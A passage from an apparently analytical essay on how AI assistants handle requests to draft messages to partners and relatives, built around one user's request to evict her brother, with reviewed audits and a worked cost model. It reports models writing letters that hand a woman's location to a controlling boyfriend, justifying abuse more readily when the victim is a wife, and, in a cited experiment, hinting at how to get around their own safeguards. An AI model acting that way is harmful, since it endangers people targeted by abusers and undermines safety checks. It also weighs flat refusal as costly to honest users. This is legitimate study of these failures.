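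GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote the letter. The other five models wrote it in 30 per cent of their English replies and 80 per cent of their Chinese ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash withheld the letter in 84 per cent of its English replies but only 2 per cent of its Chinese ones, so a woman's protection depended partly on the language she used.

In 67 per cent of cases, the reply told the woman plainly that her boyfriend's conduct was controlling or manipulative, then supplied the letter anyway. Many letters used softer wording, in which she agreed to the tracking as her own free choice and took no blame. But the boyfriend sees only the letter, and every version gives him her location.

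The boyfriend's excuse also affected the results. The five models held back in 45 per cent of replies when he spoke only of love or said that an ex had cheated on him, and in 67 per cent when he said he wanted to keep her safe. The models therefore seem to overlook controlling behaviour more easily when the controlling person has been hurt. They were more careful when the boyfriend was very distressed, although the researchers had expected sycophancy to make them less careful.

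Lyu and colleagues count declining to write the letter as part of a protective reply, which seems right for most women in this position, but not all. Someone who lives with a violent man may know that apologizing tonight is the safest way to get to a friend's house tomorrow. An assistant that flatly refuses leaves her to write the letter alone. The researchers' own model for a good reply is an advocate who thinks the request through with the woman and leaves the decision to her, and an advocate might sometimes help with the letter. They tested a single scripted message with no follow-up and didn't consult survivors, so their results can't show how often an advocate would help.

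### Help for the person doing the controlling

The same researchers had already tested requests from the abuser's side. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, an audit of six assistants, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) asked each assistant 1,600 times to justify digital abuse of a woman in the abuser's own voice. The abuse involved intimate images, tracking, repeated sexual messages or threats. The prompts also varied the relationship, whether the woman had ever consented, and how strongly she had resisted.

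Mistral Small, DeepSeek Chat, Qwen 3 Next and Gemini 3 Flash each refused fewer than 1 per cent of the requests. ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91.1 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 96.6 per cent.

When ChatGPT and Claude did comply, the woman was usually a wife or partner. ChatGPT complied with 17 per cent of the requests about a wife, a cohabiting partner or a long-term partner, and 3 per cent of those about a stranger. Claude complied with 43 out of 640 and 1 out of 320. To isolate the effect of the relationship, the researchers made 300 pairs of prompts that were identical except that one described the woman as a wife or partner and the other as a stranger or acquaintance. Naming a wife or partner raised compliance 4.4-fold in ChatGPT and 10.8-fold in Claude. These multiples aren't general rates, because most pairs came from kinds of request that had already succeeded, but compliance was also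 higher for wives and partners in the full set of prompts.

For family messages, this should be reversed, because a partner has more opportunity than a stranger to track someone or wear them down, and is more likely to have a plausible reason for asking an assistant to help.

The systems could recognise the abuse when something prompted them to. With a short preamble about a European directive on violence against women, the six systems together refused 1,918 of 1,920 requests. Every system accepted criticism of its replies afterwards, but when the researchers repeated the same requests in new conversations that day, ChatGPT and Claude again complied with about 96 per cent of the ones they had complied with before.

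The audit probably overstates the practical danger in one respect, because it counted a justification as compliance even when a warning came with it. Claude included a warning in 43 of its 54 cases. Some systems may also have treated the request as fiction. All the models in the audit date from late 2025. The 2026 test of the apology letter used newer models but covered only the victim's side, so it doesn't show whether the gap between wives and strangers has closed.

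In June, Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), in *Agentic Relationship Harm*, tested only a small open model that people can run on their own computers. Half of their 110 prompts came from users trying to manipulate someone and half from users who might be the target. One AI judge found harmful help in 69 per cent of the replies to manipulators, while a second found it in 36 per cent. Three human raters also agreed much less on whether a reply was harmful (a reliability score of 0.49, where 1 is perfect) than on whether it was a refusal (0.90).

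Tan and colleagues also built a filter that blocked every reply the judges considered harmful, but in the main test they gave it a label showing which side each user was on. Without the label, it still blocked the harmful replies, but it also blocked a good answer to someone who had asked whether a chat partner's words were manipulative. An assistant never gets that label in real use, and most of the test prompts revealed far more than Maya's.

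### Believing a user without relying on what she says

An assistant can also write a message without assuming that the user's account is true. In *TRUSTMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) built 2,000 conversations in which the user makes a claim that the assistant can't check. Each has two possible replies that do what the user asked, but only one relies on the claim. In one conversation, a user wants a reference letter saying that a young person they mentored handled a project's money honestly. The trusting reply offers to vouch for his integrity, while the cautious one offers to describe his gardening skills and his experience of managing the money.

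The researchers used these pairs to find an adjustment to a model's internal activity that makes it rely on users more or less. It worked in both directions in all six models tested. Reducing reliance on users also made the models less willing to carry out harmful tasks, but it lowered their scores on harmless tasks too. In one version of Llama 3.1, a strong reduction cut the score on harmful tasks from 25.5 to 11.2 per cent and on matching harmless tasks from 44.8 to 35.0 per cent. A milder reduction lowered them to 16.4 and 41.4 per cent.

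Only one of the paper's nine groups of scenarios involves consequences for a third person, and Lasnier and colleagues don't report its results separately. The study therefore can't show whether assistants trust users less when someone absent could be hurt. It does show that trust can be adjusted, and that lowering it for everyone would make assistants less useful to honest users. That would be especially bad for victims, who are often used to people doubting them.

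The cautious replies are a better model for family messages than general suspicion. "I want you to move out" is true if Maya wants it, whatever has happened in the flat, but "After everything you've put me through" is fair only if her account is. A draft made mostly of sentences like the first can be as firm as she likes, and it is less unfair to Daniel if she has left something out. "You owe your share of the rent" also depends on her account, but it is specific enough for him to answer.

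### Drafting, asking and refusing compared

Some invented numbers help show when the assistant should simply write the firm message. Let *p* be the chance that the user's account is accurate and that they need a firm message. If they need one and the assistant softens it, the softening does 10 points of harm. If the account is unfair and the assistant writes the firm message anyway, the message is sharper than it should be and does 6 points of harm.

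Refusing costs 8 if the user needed help. If the account is unfair, refusing still costs 3, because the user can write something unaided.

The assistant could also ask one question and then choose a draft. The question costs half a point in delay and annoyance. Suppose the answer leads to the right draft for 90 per cent of users whose accounts are accurate, but only half of those whose accounts are unfair, because some of them will mislead the assistant. The expected costs are then:

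- Firm draft: 6(1 − *p*)
- Softened draft: 10*p*
- Refusal: 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*)
- One question: 0.5 + (0.1 × 10*p*) + (0.5 × 6(1 − *p*))

| Chance the account is accurate | Firm draft | Softened draft | Refusal | One question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6 | 9.0 | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

On these numbers, asking is best when the chance is between about 29 and 63 per cent. Above that range the assistant should write the firm draft without asking, and below it the softened one. If softening a needed message could get someone badly hurt, that harm might be scored at 30 instead of 10. Asking would then be better than the firm draft only when the chance was below about 42 per cent, so the assistant should be readier to write firmly without asking when the recipient might be more dangerous.

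Nobody knows the real value of *p*. Accounts are rarely completely accurate or completely unfair, and a frightened person can exaggerate. The example is still useful because it shows which facts matter. Refusing is never the best choice in the example, since an honest user gets no help and a dishonest one loses little.

Refusal makes sense when no explanation from the user could justify the request, as with the prompts in the Barcelona audit. Nothing a man could add about his wife would make it right to threaten her with her private photographs, so the assistant has no reason to ask him for more details.

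### What one question can find out

Asking users a question is a poor way to detect lying. If every user gave whatever answer produced the firm draft, asking would lose half a point and change nothing. Determined users can also learn what to say. *Anticipating and Responding to Emerging Forms of Technology-facilitated Gender-Based Violence* (Kim, 2026) describes an experiment on assistants and coercive control in which responses from some commercial products included hints on how to get around their own safeguards.

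It works better for finding out what an honest user has left out. Counsellors face a similar problem when they suspect abuse that a client doesn't recognise. In Counseling Today's *Working through the hurt* (2014), Brandon Ballantyne, a Pennsylvania counsellor who does domestic violence evaluations, suggests asking clients what would be a sign of a problem, without telling them there is one. He tries not to plant ideas because he wants the answer to come from them.

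The assistant could ask Maya:

> Is there anything about how Daniel might react that I should know before you send this?

She might say that he has been frightening her, or that he has stopped sleeping and she is worried about him. The question doesn't suggest either answer or require her to sympathise with him. The assistant can ask it with the firm draft rather than before it, so that a user in a hurry doesn't have to wait, but she may then send the text without answering.

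She should also be free to ignore the question. A person whose partner reads her phone may have good reason not to type an answer, and insisting on one could leave a record for him to find.

### Maya's request, with and without a threat

Suppose Maya answers that Daniel will probably just go back to bed. This doesn't prove that the household is safe, but it gives the assistant no reason to depart from what each view already recommends. Now suppose she answers that last week he stood in her doorway and said she'd be sorry if she ever tried to throw him out. A short draft would suit her better than any of the earlier ones:

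> Daniel, I need you to move out by Friday. I'm not going to discuss it. Text me only about the rent and your things.

| View | Maya's request as typed | After Daniel's threat |
|---|---|---|
| Serve only the user | Whatever wording she chooses, with advice that the insult may backfire | The short draft, or no text until she is safe |
| Don't wrong the recipient | The firm draft, without the insult | The short draft, with no insult and no threat in return |
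| Consider the recipient, user's aims first | The firm draft, with a line about the hospital team | The short draft, while Maya contacts the hospital team herself |
| Weigh both equally | The talk-first draft, or a later date | The short draft, with help for Daniel arranged through the hospital team |

The views largely agree once Daniel has threatened Maya. The talk-first draft would have her sit down alone with him that evening, so it no longer serves her nearly as well as the other drafts. Someone who gives the siblings equal weight would probably reject it too, because her safety matters more than his comfort. Daniel still needs somewhere to sleep, but someone other than Maya can arrange it.

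Her safety is more urgent than the message. A text telling Daniel to leave could provoke him while she is in the next room, so the assistant should first ask whether she is safe tonight. It could suggest that she send the text from somewhere else, or let someone else tell him. This is simpler than the problem in *Tarasoff*, because the person in danger is the user. Most people with psychosis are not violent, but a new threat may mean that Daniel is getting worse, which is another reason to tell his hospital team.

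The assistant should also direct her to the police or a domestic abuse service, and not try to plan her escape by itself. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) had experts review four models' answers about abuse carried out through technology. According to Lyu's group, the experts rated most of the answers inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe, and 60 per cent lacked critical safety warnings.

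The assistant still has only Maya's word for the threat, and someone who wanted her brother out could invent one. But if the assistant wrongly believes her, Daniel receives a curt text that doesn't accuse him of anything, whereas if it wrongly doubts her, she may be alone in the flat with him when he reads an invitation to talk. It should therefore take her word about the danger when it decides how to write to him.

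The assistant would need to take more care if she asked for a message telling the whole family that Daniel is violent. That message would consist almost entirely of the accusation, and he could lose the support of relatives who might otherwise take him in. The assistant could instead help her tell their parents exactly what he said and when, without any general judgment of him.
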